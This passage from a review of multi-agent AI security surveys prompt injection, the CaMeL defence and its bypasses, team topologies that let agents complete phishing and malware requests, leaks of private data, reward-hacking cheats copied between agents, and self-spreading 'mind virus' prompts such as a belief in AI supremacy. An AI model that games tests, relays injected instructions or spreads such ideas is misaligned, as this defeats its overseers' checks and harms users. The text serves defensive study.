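| C: sending and changing | It reads everything, but she approves each message or deletion | Replies while she is busy or asleep |

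Blocking Moltbook alone would not remove property A, because strangers can also email Leila. To remove property C, her assistant would have to stop opening addresses it had made up itself, as well as stop sending email. Willison points out that an agent can leak data by loading an image or opening a web page, because the address it requests can contain the stolen text.

She could instead use two agents, one for the forum and one for her mailbox. This works only if nothing passes from the first to the second. If the forum agent saves its tips in a folder that the mailbox agent reads, the folder is a shared store through which a malicious post can reach the mailbox agent. Persistent memory could likewise carry a post from one session to the next, so a rule that applies within a session also has to treat old notes as untrusted if they came from strangers.

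Meta does not present the rule as a complete defence. The rule does not prevent an agent's own mistakes, or less serious effects of an injection, such as a false statement in a summary. A person may also approve a harmful action without reading it.

### Agents that need all three kinds of access

One objection to Meta's rule is that the most useful agents need all three kinds of access. People want an email assistant because it can read a message from someone new, look up the relevant details and reply. An assistant that had to ask Leila before each reply would save her some typing but little attention. Meta acknowledges that some uses people want are hard to fit within the rule, such as agents that work in the background, where asking for approval would be disruptive or ineffective.

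Frequent approval requests may also stop working as a safeguard, because people who see dozens a day tend to accept them all. Security researchers call this user fatigue. Developers, meanwhile, have been moving towards agents that ask for approval less often. In 2026, Willison noted that Anthropic had made a more autonomous mode the default in its programming agent, Claude Code, on several plans.

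One answer is to control individual actions instead of whole categories of access. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) advises companies to check who an agent is acting for and limit it to permitted tasks, because a valid login doesn't establish which actions the company has authorised. Leila's assistant might be allowed to send calendar invitations to her colleagues but need approval to email an address it found in a forum post. To enforce that rule, the software has to track where the address came from.

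### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, a system that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2025, tracks this for every piece of data. It lets an agent keep all three kinds of access but restricts how information moves between them. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, and Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain the design. If Leila asked her assistant to summarise the top forum post and email the summary to her colleague Ben, it would work as follows:

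1. A language model called the planner reads Leila's request but no outside text. It writes a short program that fetches the post, gets a summary and sends it to Ben.
2. Ordinary software, called an interpreter, runs the program and fetches the post. The planner never sees it.
3. A second language model, the reader, summarises the post. It has no tools, so it can't send email or open files even if the post persuades it to try.
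4. The interpreter stores the summary with tags that record where it came from and who may read it. Anything made from the summary inherits these tags.
5. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks the tags against a set of rules. It then allows the action, blocks it or asks Leila.

If the post tells agents to forward password-reset emails, only the reader receives that instruction. The program has no step that opens Leila's mailbox, and the post can't add one. The worst it can do here is corrupt the summary that Ben receives.

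The tags and rules guard against a different attack. Suppose Leila asks the assistant to send a document to a client whose address is in some shared meeting notes. An attacker who can edit the notes could replace the address with their own. Every step of the program would be correct, but the document would go to the attacker. CaMeL tags the address as coming from an untrusted source, so a rule can require Leila's approval before the assistant sends anything to it. Willison's earlier design, which had two models but no tags, did not prevent this attack.

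In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) define CaMeL's main guarantee, control-flow integrity, as keeping the agent's tool use within a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information. Outside text can affect which of the plan's existing branches the agent follows, but it can't add a new one. CaMeL also enforces its data rules every time the agent uses a tool.

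Even a completely fooled reader has no way to act, so this protection doesn't depend on recognising an attack or training the reader to resist one.

### What CaMeL costs

The guarantee makes agents less capable. *SecureClaw* (2026) ran CaMeL on AgentDojo, a standard set of tasks and injection attacks for agents with tools. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. The paper's own defence, also called SecureClaw, completed 59 but let a few attacks through.

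CaMeL's designers were more positive and wrote that it "effectively solves" AgentDojo. The later test used an adapted version of their software, which may explain some of the difference. The choice of model probably also matters, because the planner must write a working program without seeing the data.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) compared the design with undefended agents on a harder task, operating a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Their version kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. Planning was hard because the planner had to prepare for every window or pop-up that might appear. Its programs averaged about 40 branches, compared with four for AgentDojo tasks. Smaller open-source models improved by up to 19%, so detailed advance planning can also help a weak agent.

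These losses may shrink as models improve. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that a version of CaMeL for teams of agents reduced task success less when the underlying models were more capable, and only modestly with the strongest ones. An owner who wants an agent to handle anything that comes up would still have to accept a more limited one. In 2025, researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere described several safer designs for agents, including ones related to CaMeL, which they said work by preventing agents from "solving arbitrary tasks" (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*).

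### What CaMeL does not cover

Some ordinary requests don't fit a plan written in advance. If Leila says "do whatever the client asks in her email", the right actions depend on text that the planner isn't allowed to read. CaMeL treats the client's instructions as data, which makes it safe but also prevents the agent from doing the job.

Attackers can also manipulate the agent within the approved plan, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. For example, a plan might include a step that closes any cookie notice, and an attacker could disguise an advertisement as one. The agent would then click on the advertisement and open the attacker's website without leaving its plan. Rules about data help little here, because a click at the same point on the screen may be harmless on one page and dangerous on another.

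Somebody has to write CaMeL's rules and keep them up to date, and if the rules are too strict, the user faces constant requests for approval. CaMeL checks each rule only when the agent is about to use a tool, so it can't naturally express a rule that something must eventually happen. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team that wants every incident ticket closed or passed on before the agent finishes. To handle such rules, they added a check of the whole plan before it runs.

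CaMeL also trusts the user's request. It offers no protection when an agent mistakes a stranger for its owner, as Ash did on Discord.

The guarantee can also fail when agents work together, even if they all use CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team with a coordinator, an agent that searched a database and an agent that sent messages. They planted an instruction in the database to email job applicants' details to an outside address, then asked the team to send a colleague a summary of some applications. The first two agents correctly handled the planted text as untrusted data. But the coordinator put the summary into its request to the messaging agent. That agent's planner treats whatever the coordinator writes as its user's instruction, so it read the planted text as a command and sent the details out.

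The researchers had switched off CaMeL's rules about data to test the plan's protection alone. A rule restricting email to approved recipients might have stopped this leak. In their wider tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time when each agent used it separately. To stop the remaining attacks, they gave the agents two channels, one for trusted instructions and one for outside data. The receiving agent's planner could read only the first, and no attack in the tests succeeded.

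## Experiments on how teams of agents are arranged

CaMeL protects a team of agents from outsiders but not from a malicious user. The hackers whom Anthropic calls GTG-1002 had to divide their operation into innocent-looking tasks themselves. A team of agents divides up every request, so it may do that work for an attacker. In a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, Hagag and colleagues measured whether this makes harmful requests more likely to succeed, and how much their success depends on how the agents are connected.

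### Three kinds of task and 13 arrangements

The study adapted three sets of harmful tasks that other researchers had written for single agents:

- 100 browser tasks, such as phishing, fraud and defamation
- 44 desktop tasks, such as harassment and forging identity documents, which an agent does by looking at the screen and using the mouse and keyboard
- 160 code tasks, each asking for a malicious program such as ransomware or spyware

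A further 42 to 50 ordinary tasks of each kind showed how useful each team was.

Hagag and colleagues kept the tasks the same and changed only how the agents were arranged. The baseline was one agent working alone. Three arrangements paired an orchestrator, which plans the work, with a single executor, which carries it out. In three more, the orchestrator directed two, three or four specialists, each with only some of the tools. For example, the four browser specialists could click, fill in forms, scroll or open pages, and the four code specialists designed, wrote, reviewed and tested a program.

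All six of those teams were stars with the orchestrator at the centre. Two other arrangements had no orchestrator and connected four specialists in a chain or a mesh. The last four arrangements gave the agents in a star or a mesh more memory, which brings the total to 13.

Each attempt had one of four outcomes. The system could refuse while planning, or an agent could refuse after receiving its part of the work. If neither happened in time, the team either took some harmful action without finishing or completed the harmful task. The table shows how often GPT-4o, the main model in the study, completed the task.

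| Arrangement | Browser | Desktop | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 10% | 4.5% | 9.4% |
| Star with four specialists | 31% | 9.1% | 17.5% |
| Chain of four specialists | 16% | 15.9% | 42.5% |
| Mesh of four specialists | 7% | 13.6% | 20.6% |

No arrangement was safest for every kind of task. The star was the worst choice for browser tasks but the least bad team for the other two kinds. Some differences are too small to rely on. The desktop figures range from two completed tasks to seven, and the mesh's advantage over a single agent on browser tasks is only three tasks in 100. But the star's result on browser tasks and the chain's on code tasks are much too large to be due to chance.

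On browser tasks, an orchestrator with one executor completed 3% to 5% of the harmful requests, fewer than the single agent did. An orchestrator with two specialists completed 38%. On code tasks, even one executor raised the share of harmful requests completed to between 14.4% and 25%.

Performance on ordinary tasks did not reveal these risks. The four-specialist star completed 97.6% of the browser tasks, compared with 92.9% for the single agent and 81% for the mesh. A developer who chose a team by its performance would have picked the star, even though it was three times as likely as a single agent to complete a harmful request.

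### What each agent can see

One browser task was to send an email impersonating a supplier and requesting confidential project details. GPT-4o refused when it worked alone. In the star arrangement, the orchestrator told one specialist to fill in the address, then the subject, then the message, and told another to click "Send". Neither specialist had seen the original request, because the software gave each one a fresh context containing only the latest instruction. The team sent the email in four steps, and no agent refused.

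Hagag and colleagues conclude that dividing a task can leave no agent responsible for judging the whole. Agents in the mesh could see the full goal, so each had a chance to refuse. The code chain followed the normal engineering order of design, writing, review and testing, so a request for malware may have looked like an ordinary specification by the time it reached the later agents.

The specialists' narrow view can't be the whole explanation, because the orchestrator received the entire request. In the four-specialist star, GPT-4o refused at the planning stage only 45% of the time, compared with 75% when it worked alone. When it orchestrated a single executor that carried out a whole plan, it refused at least 90% of the time. One possible reason for the difference is that the four-specialist orchestrator was told to pick a specialist and name the exact button or box to use, which may have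 made it focus on the mechanics of the request rather than its purpose.

Letting every agent read the others' actions and reasoning did not consistently reduce the rate of completed harmful tasks, which also suggests that a narrow view is not the main problem. With this shared memory, the rate barely changed in the browser star, from 31% to 33%. It rose from 17.5% to 23.8% in the code star and from 13.6% to 18.2% in the desktop mesh. Only the code mesh clearly improved, from 20.6% to 15%. A shared history may help agents recognise a harmful project, but it may also help them carry it out. In a summary of the paper, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot predict these effects or fully explain them.

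### Models that refuse in almost every arrangement

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the results differ for newer models. The next table shows completed harmful tasks in the browser for all six models.

| Model | One agent | Star, two specialists | Star, four specialists | Chain | Mesh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10% | 38% | 31% | 16% | 7% |
| Qwen3-VL | 9% | 40% | 37% | 21% | 20% |
| Llama 70B | 27% | 42% | 35% | 26% | 36% |
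| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1% | 7% | 1% | 3% | 5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 2% | 3% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 1% | 3% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of the harmful browser tasks in each of the 13 arrangements. The paper reports a 0% rate on code tasks in every arrangement, but its detailed results show two completed tasks out of 160 in the chain and one in a version of the mesh. This discrepancy hardly changes the conclusion.

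The effect of model choice seriously limits the case for topology. Moving GPT-4o from working alone to a two-specialist star raised its rate by 28 percentage points. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.4 in the same star lowered the rate by 37 points. Hagag, Anderson and colleagues write that "the model matters as much or more than the architecture". GPT-5.4 was also one of the two models that Isak and Dressman found no easier to misuse when they split a project across separate conversations. A developer with access to such a model would probably prevent more of this misuse by using it than by rearranging agents that run on a weaker one.

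GPT-5.4 did worse on desktop tasks. It completed five of the harmful ones (11.4%) alone, seven (15.9%) with an orchestrator and one executor, and three (6.8%) in either a star or a mesh of four specialists. These counts are small, so the effect of the arrangement is uncertain. More worryingly, GPT-5.4 alone completed more harmful tasks than GPT-4o, which completed only two. Skill explains part of this difference, since GPT-5.4 could do 42% of the ordinary desktop tasks and GPT-4o only 2%. The teams of four specialists may not have been more careful than GPT-5.4 alone, because their success on ordinary tasks was also lower, at 22% in the star and 28% in the mesh. The researchers suggest that clicks at points on a screen are harder to recognise as harmful than browser commands or code.

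The study covers only harmful requests from users. It doesn't cover prompt injection or the spread of bad behaviour from one faulty agent, and none of the teams included an agent to monitor the others.

### The claim that topology outweighs the model

In their position paper *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026) go much further. They argue that a team's safety depends on its topology, not on the scale of its models or their alignment (how well training has made them behave as intended).

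Their evidence comes from loan decisions. They generated 5,760 fictional applications, covering every combination of a set of names, credit scores, incomes, ages, visa statuses and loan sizes. Four agents running on the same model assessed each application, each with a different role: consumer advocate, data scientist, regulator or risk manager. In the sequential arrangement, each agent read the application and the opinions of those before it, and the last one made the decision. The researchers then changed only the order of the agents, testing all 24 possible orders for two Llama models and eight for a Qwen model.

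| Model | Parameters | Lowest approval rate | Highest approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 36.4% | 95.4% |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 71.5% | 93.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 72 billion | 71.5% | 93.0% |

Even with the larger Llama model, the most lenient speaking order approved about 1,250 more applications than the strictest. Approval was lowest when the risk manager spoke first and highest when the data scientist did. This effect of topology would have been hard to detect through output moderation, because each opinion in the chain could look reasonable by itself.

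Bajaj and colleagues also report that larger models deferred more. Agents running on the small model agreed about 90% of the time and corrected 20% of errors, while those running on the large models agreed more than 99.9% of the time and corrected fewer than 0.1%. High agreement alone is weak evidence of deference, since four copies of one model may reach the same view independently. The effect of the order is better evidence, because the applications and the agents' instructions stayed the same.

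In a second arrangement, the four agents gave their opinions separately and a fifth, the judge, decided. This removed the effect of order but led the small model to approve 98.3% of all applications and 95% of those with low credit scores. Such a system treats different groups almost equally only because it approves nearly everyone, so it is no use to a lender. The larger Llama model was more selective, approving 75% of applicants with low credit scores and 90% of those with high ones.

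Scale mattered in these experiments, contrary to the paper's claim that sensitivity to order does not shrink with it. With the larger Llama model, the gap between the strictest and most lenient orders shrank from 59 points to about 22, and the arrangement with a judge went from useless to workable. The experiments also can't show that alignment is unimportant, because they never compared models with more and less safety training. Hagag and colleagues' comparison comes closer to testing this, and the choice of model made a very large difference in their results.

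The two studies are compatible if we drop the sweeping claim. A well-trained model can recognise a request for ransomware from almost any position in a team. A borderline loan application has no obvious answer, so the model's decision may depend on whose opinion it read first. Topology therefore probably matters more for judgements on which reasonable people differ than for obvious misuse.

Bajaj and colleagues recommend that developers test several arrangements before using a team for important decisions, and that regulators require developers to disclose the arrangement they choose. This advice is sensible even if the paper's main claim is wrong. Testing every order is practical for four agents, but eight agents have 40,320 possible orders, so a developer would have to test a sample.

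### Private data in six networks

A team can also leak information that only one of its members should have. *Topology Matters* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test called MAMA (Multi-Agent Memory Attack) to measure how such leaks depend on the network.

A team of four, five or six agents received a harmless question, such as what the identification number on an adoption certificate is for. One agent, the target, also received a fictional private document, in this case a certificate with a child's name and date of birth. Another agent, the attacker, tried to obtain these details by presenting its questions as necessary for the task. The remaining agents simply tried to help. In an earlier version, the model often refused when the prompt openly told the attacker to steal data.

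For up to ten rounds, every agent read its neighbours' latest answers and wrote a new one. The researchers then counted how many of 104 private details the attacker's final answer revealed, either word for word or clearly enough for another model to infer them. They tried six networks: the chain, the star, a circle, a branching tree, a star whose outer agents were also linked in a ring, and a fully connected network in which every agent read every other agent's answers. The table shows the average share of details that leaked in teams of six.

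| Network | Llama 3.1 70B | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 25.3% | 18.7% | 4.5% |
| Star with outer ring | 23.6% | 15.0% | 2.6% |
| Star | 23.2% | 16.4% | 2.2% |
| Circle | 17.0% | 12.8% | 3.3% |
| Tree | 15.1% | 12.4% | 2.4% |
| Chain | 13.0% | 11.5% | 2.2% |

With Llama, the fully connected network leaked about twice as much as the chain. The distance between attacker and target explains most of the difference. In one set of chain tests, the attacker obtained 21.8% of the details when it was next to the target, 13.5% from two steps away, 6.4% from three, 3.5% from four and 1.3% from the far end. Across the chain, attackers next to the target generally got 22% to 28% of the details, about the same as in the fully connected network. So a chain gives little protection if the untrusted agent is next to the target. In a star, leakage was 26% to 31% when either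 the attacker or the target was the hub, but about 13% when both were outer agents.

Liu and colleagues call topology the dominant factor, which is true for Llama but not across the models they tested. GPT-4o leaked between about 1% and 5% in every network and team size, always less than Llama's lowest rate, which was 6.8% in a five-agent tree. With GPT-4o-mini, the six-agent tree leaked slightly more than the fully connected network, though a difference this small may be chance.

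Dates and places leaked most, names seldom did, and details such as social security and credit card numbers almost never did. Most leaks happened within the first three or four rounds, so a limit on conversation length would have to be very strict to help. The study did not test filtering the target's messages, which might have caught many of the details without changing the network.

MAMA's results also conflict with the idea of letting every agent see the whole task. The mesh did best against misuse in the browser, while the fully connected network leaked the most private data. The chain leaked little but did worst against malicious code. More context may help agents recognise a harmful request, but it also gives them more information to leak.

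### Why individually safe agents may not form a safe group

According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, models that each pass safety tests alone can still cause harm together. For example, someone might split a cyberattack or the making of a dangerous chemical among several models. Harm can also arise without a malicious user, because small errors can build up as agents pass work along, and agents that serve their owners faithfully can come into conflict when those owners want different things.

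The report also raises the possibility that large numbers of simple systems could develop harmful goals or abilities that none of them has alone. It calls this more speculative and says researchers' understanding of it is rudimentary.

The evidence strongly supports only the claim that individually safe agents can form an unsafe team. GPT-4o agents arranged in a star are an example, because the same model usually refused the same requests when it worked alone. This doesn't mean that teams are usually less safe, and a team can be more robust than one agent if its members detect each other's mistakes. GPT-5.4's refusals mostly carried over from one agent to a team, but testing it alone could not have shown that they would. GPT-4o, Qwen3-VL and Claude Sonnet 4 also refused most harmful browser tasks when they worked alone, but of these three, only Sonnet 4 stayed reliable in every team.

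### Advice for one owner and for several

The Australian government adopted the same premise in August 2026. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026) summarises a longer report of the same name by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) of the Gradient Institute. The report is advice and doesn't commit the government to any policy. It classifies teams by who controls the agents, because that determines who can fix a problem.

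An organisation that owns every agent can change any part of the team. Reid and colleagues advise it to make agents exchange structured forms instead of free text. In their example, a contractor asks an assistant for a flight to Sydney, and the assistant passes the request on as a sentence. The booking agent guesses the missing details and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. If it had received a form with the departure airport and cabin class left blank, it would have asked for them. Forms prevent misunderstandings, but they would probably not have stopped the phishing email in Hagag and colleagues' study, where the orchestrator's instructions were already precise.

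Their advice to check the final result against the user's original task is more relevant to misuse, though they recommend it mainly for catching errors. To stop misuse, the checker would also have to judge whether the task was harmful before the team sent the email. That would be output moderation applied to the whole team. It could also ease the conflict between context and privacy, because one trusted checker could see everything while the other agents saw only what they needed. Hagag and colleagues' orchestrator shows that seeing the whole request isn't enough, so the checker would have to be explicitly assigned to judge harm.

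To protect private data, the report recommends keeping a separate context for each person and task, and giving agents only information they may pass on. An agent that delegates to another should give it narrower permissions than its own. In group decisions, agents should answer before they see the others' answers, and the order in which they contribute should vary. Both measures address the kind of effect that Bajaj and colleagues found in loan decisions. Using different models may also help, but the benefit is limited because different models often make the same mistakes. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 models in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

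Reid and colleagues also describe a failure among agents from different companies. In mid-2025, in a public experiment called the AI Village, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file whose name implied it held the list. Other agents treated the file as proof that the list existed, and four of them searched for it over four days while people repeatedly told them it wasn't real. Because the false belief spread through shared file storage, checking only the agents' messages would have missed part of the problem. Reid and colleagues suggest recording who created each shared file and on what evidence.

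They advise organisations to test the complete team in conditions close to real use, starting with few agents and limited actions. Testers should also introduce faults, such as a missing agent or a corrupted result, and see whether the team recovers.

When the agents belong to several organisations, no single organisation can inspect or rearrange the whole team, so they need an agreement and some shared infrastructure. Even a structured form can fail if its terms are ambiguous. In the report's hypothetical example, a buyer's agent orders 18 bags of coffee for 7 March, and a supplier's agent reads the same entries as 18 crates for 3 July. The organisations should therefore agree on what each term means and have the shared system enforce a common message format. The report also recommends that they test their agents together, restrict them to monitored channels and tag each instruction with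 its origin, much as CaMeL tags data.

Agents from different organisations can cause harm without exchanging a faulty message. For example, if two sellers' pricing agents each learn to match the other's increases, customers can end up paying more even though the agents never discussed prices. A message filter would have nothing to block, and neither seller has much reason to complain. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources suggests monitoring the whole market for synchronised price changes and pausing activity when a suspicious pattern appears. Participants would have to share data with whoever does the monitoring. On the open internet, where agents have no common authority, an organisation can tightly restrict its own agent or have it deal only with agents that meet voluntary standards. However, the identity and reputation systems needed to verify those standards are not yet widely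 available.

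## Experiments on how behaviour spreads between agents

Hagag and colleagues gave whole teams of agents a harmful request and counted how often the teams completed it. Their results don't show whether one agent's bad behaviour spreads to others. Other researchers have tested this by having one agent cheat, or giving it a false claim or a strange belief, and then tracking what the other agents did.

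### Copying a teammate's cheat

Reward hacking means getting a high score on a task in a way its designers did not intend. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on how it spreads among agents, using six commercial models and about 20,000 agents. Vaid preregistered each experiment by writing down its design and predictions before running it.

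Every agent received a programming problem with a set of visible tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. A cheating agent wrote code that detected the faulty test and returned its wrong answer, which the instructions explicitly forbade.

Agents running the study's main model, gpt-5.6-luna, cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round. The system labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

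These teams produced their own cheats, so part of that gap could reflect problems that were easier to cheat on. To isolate the effect of exposure, Vaid planted records containing a cheat, gave each group of agents the same problems, and changed one feature of the record at a time. Among gpt-5.6-luna agents, 96% cheated after seeing a single accepted cheat, compared with 44% of those that saw none. The same exposure raised gpt-4.1's rate from 9% to 86% and gpt-5.6-terra's from 17% to 58%.

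The high starting rate of 44% is probably due in large part to one sentence in the instructions, stating that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Single agents given this sentence, with no teammates' work to copy, cheated in 30 of 68 cases, compared with four of 68 for agents with an empty record and no such sentence. Much of the cheating therefore did not depend on links between agents, and changing the instructions might have prevented it.

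The choice of model mattered at least as much. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another team's finding that the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so a developer can't assume that every model from one company will resist copying cheats.

### Cheats that are rejected but still visible

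Agents copied a cheat less often when it was labelled "rejected" in the record, but most still copied it. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when agents were told in an added line that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater.

In another experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only one of 172 cheats. The next agent saw the cheat with the reviewer's label, and 59 of the 172 agents (34%) cheated. The experiment had no matched control group, so it isn't clear how many of the 59 would have cheated without seeing the cheat.

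Vaid offers two explanations for the copying. The "accepted" label may act as permission, and the code shows how to pass a test that no correct answer can pass. Rejecting the cheat removes the permission, but the code still shows the method.

This is a serious weakness in moderation that flags bad outputs but leaves them where other agents can read them. The AI reviewer identified cheats almost perfectly, but the next agent could still read the cheater's code. A safer system would hide the rejected code and keep only a note of what was wrong with it. Vaid recommends testing whether removing rejected cheats stops the spread, which nobody appears to have done yet.

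Cheating code would have to be removed before other agents read it. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat on one problem cheated 70% of the time on a new problem in the same conversation, even though the record was now empty. The rate was 32% for agents that had seen no cheat on the first problem. The gap was much smaller, 39% against 32%, when a new agent continued the work and had nothing but its predecessor's notes. Starting a new session may therefore remove most of the effect.

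The main limitation of these experiments is that the agents had no honest way to pass. An agent has less reason to copy another agent's cheating when its problem can be solved honestly.

### Spread through a network

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could read the previous round's code from six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and no submission had a label. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. This increase of about 40% a round implies a reproduction number above 1. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

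Cheating reached 34% of agents in networks with randomly arranged links and 26% in networks where an agent's neighbours were also linked to each other, but there were too few networks to be confident that the difference is real. When the agents moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 cheated.

Each agent in these networks had the same number of links, so the results can't show what happens when the cheater is a hub. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) directly studied the effect of an agent's position in the network. They simulated a game in which two linked agents each pick one of two words and score if the words match. Agents remember their last five encounters, and over time the whole population usually settles on one word as its convention.

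The researchers then started with populations of 10,000 agents that all agreed on one word, and replaced some of them with committed agents that always used the other word. They looked for the smallest share of committed agents that overturned the convention in at least half of the runs. The table gives the median share.

| Position of the committed agents | Most uneven network | More even network |
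|---|---|---|
| Hubs | 3% | 6% |
| Random | 16% | 13% |
| Poorly connected agents | 35% | 15% |

In the most uneven network, about half of the agents had four or five links, while the best-connected 2.5% had between 36 and 100. An attacker using the hubs would typically need about 260 agents, slightly more than the entire top 2.5%, compared with 1,600 at random positions or 3,500 among poorly connected agents.

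Output moderation would struggle to stop such an attack, because committed agents only repeat a permitted word. Protecting the hubs would be more practical, for example by checking who controls them. However, results varied widely around the medians. In some cases the convention collapsed without any committed agents, and in others it changed only when every agent was committed. The simulation also used response patterns extracted from GPT-4o and three other older models. Choosing between two words is also much simpler than most work that agents do.

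### Whether dense networks are more dangerous

In *NetSafe*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) concluded that highly connected teams are more vulnerable to misinformation. They put one attacker in a team with five honest agents, had the team judge whether factual statements were true, and let the agents read their neighbours' answers and revise their own over several rounds. The table shows the honest agents' accuracy.

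| Network | First answers | Final answers |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | 93% | 84% |
| Fully connected | 94% | 80% |
| Cycle | 94% | 78% |
| Tree | 94% | 75% |
| Star | 95% | 67% |

The fully connected network had the most links but came second, so these results don't support a simple rule about density. The attacker's position probably explains more. Judging by the paper's centrality scores, the attacker was at the hub of the star but at one end of the chain. On maths problems, the fully connected network finished with the highest accuracy, although the networks differed by less than three percentage points.

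Denser connections also helped honest agents influence the attacker. When the attacker defended prejudiced statements, its accuracy at identifying bias rose from about 5% to 23% in the fully connected network but never passed 11% in the tree. The honest agents almost never adopted its prejudice. They also resisted openly harmful material, even when five of the six agents were attackers. The main model, GPT-4o-mini, dates from 2024, and the tests with harmful material used the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the accuracy figures may not apply to current models.

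More recent work suggests that density has the opposite effect. In *Corrupting Ties*, Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues (2026) replaced selected agents' answers with biased ones while teams predicted people's incomes, reoffending or readmission to hospital. Teams connected in chains and cycles changed their decisions most, while those in fully connected and mesh networks changed theirs less. This is probably because an agent in a dense network reads several other answers alongside the biased one, while the next agent in a chain may have nothing to compare it with. In a star network, a biased answer from the central agent had a larger effect than one from an outer agent, which is consistent with both earlier studies.

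The number of attackers can matter more than the network's density or the attackers' position in it. In *Colosseum* (2026), several agents repeated a false claim that a colleague was away all week. Belief in the claim rose roughly in step with the number of agents repeating it in most of the network shapes tested.

Removing links between agents isn't enough to make a team safe. There is stronger evidence for limiting the central agent's influence, though that agent may also be best placed to correct the others.

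### Ideas that ask to be passed on

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against treating topology as the main remedy. A mind virus here is an idea or goal that leads an agent to pass it on to others. The researchers created these viruses by having a language model rewrite prompts over many generations, keeping the versions that spread best.

Researchers first planted ideas in one of six agents working on a shared coding project. A belief in AI supremacy over humans spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen model, but not among those running GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5. Harmless ideas, such as a devotion to whales, spread more widely. Truly dangerous actions were rare, even among agents that had adopted the supremacy belief.

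Topology affected adoption, which was low when the first agent could message only one teammate, who then had to persuade the others. But the researchers had developed these prompts in fully connected teams, so prompts designed to spread through an intermediary might have led to higher adoption.

A second set of experiments tested longer chains, in which pairs of agents met briefly and kept only their files afterwards. Some ideas survived because they led each agent to copy them into a file that the software loaded into the agent's instructions at the start of every session. Agents that stored an idea there passed it on in 55% of later meetings, compared with 17% when the idea was in another file, mostly because they didn't bring it up. At 55%, each agent would need to meet only two others for the idea to keep spreading. Stopping agents from editing their own standing instructions would make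 these ideas much less persistent.

A much simpler defence worked even better. The researchers added a short paragraph to the agents' instructions warning them about self-spreading ideas. The warning protected the agents almost completely, even when the researchers tried to develop new versions of the ideas that could overcome it. Some warned agents also persuaded the agent that had contacted them to delete the idea from its files.

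The same method failed to produce ideas that spread through posts on a simulated Moltbook. Agents trusted posts less than direct messages, and other content diluted the idea. The only moderate success was on Gemini 3 Flash, with a version that used an installation script to overwrite the agent's instructions. On the real Moltbook, the researchers found several attempts but no evidence of a very successful one. They call the risk "real but currently limited".

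GPT-5.4 resisted the belief in AI supremacy but was about as susceptible as Claude Haiku 4.5 to ideas about what agents should do, such as run a script from an unknown source.

A paragraph of instructions worked well here, although an explicit rule against cheating failed in Vaid's experiments. One possible reason is that a mind virus must include a request to pass it on, which a warned model can recognise, while a teammate's cheating code contains no request and looks like a useful example.

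### Influence that text filters would miss

Some influence is harder to recognise. *Thought Virus* (Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues, 2026) used numbers that happen to shift a model's preferences. For example, the number 613 makes the small model Qwen2.5-7B more likely to answer "lion" when asked for its favourite animal. The researchers found such numbers by trying every one from 000 to 999.

Researchers told the first agent in a chain of six to favour a chosen number and spread its enthusiasm for that number. They discarded the few conversations that mentioned the target animal and asked every agent for its favourite animal. On average, the last agent named the lion about three times as often as it would have without any conversation.

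Talking about numbers, even random ones, accounted for part of that increase. The chosen numbers roughly doubled the last agent's mentions of lions compared with random numbers. The difference at the end of the chain was statistically significant for only three of the ten animals. The effect weakened with distance, so a longer chain offers some protection.

Preferences about animals are harmless, so the researchers also tested truthfulness, using three agents. They compared numbers that had made the model more truthful with numbers that had made it less truthful. The difference in accuracy averaged one percentage point for the first agent and 0.4 points for the third. Agents given either set of numbers did much better than a model openly instructed to behave badly.

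These effects are too small to be an urgent danger, and they come from small, older models. But moderation can miss them, because a filter that searches the messages for lions or falsehoods would find nothing. A filter might still flag an agent that keeps praising the number 613. Using different models in one team might also help, since a number linked to lions in one model may not be linked to them in another.

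### Coordination without a message channel

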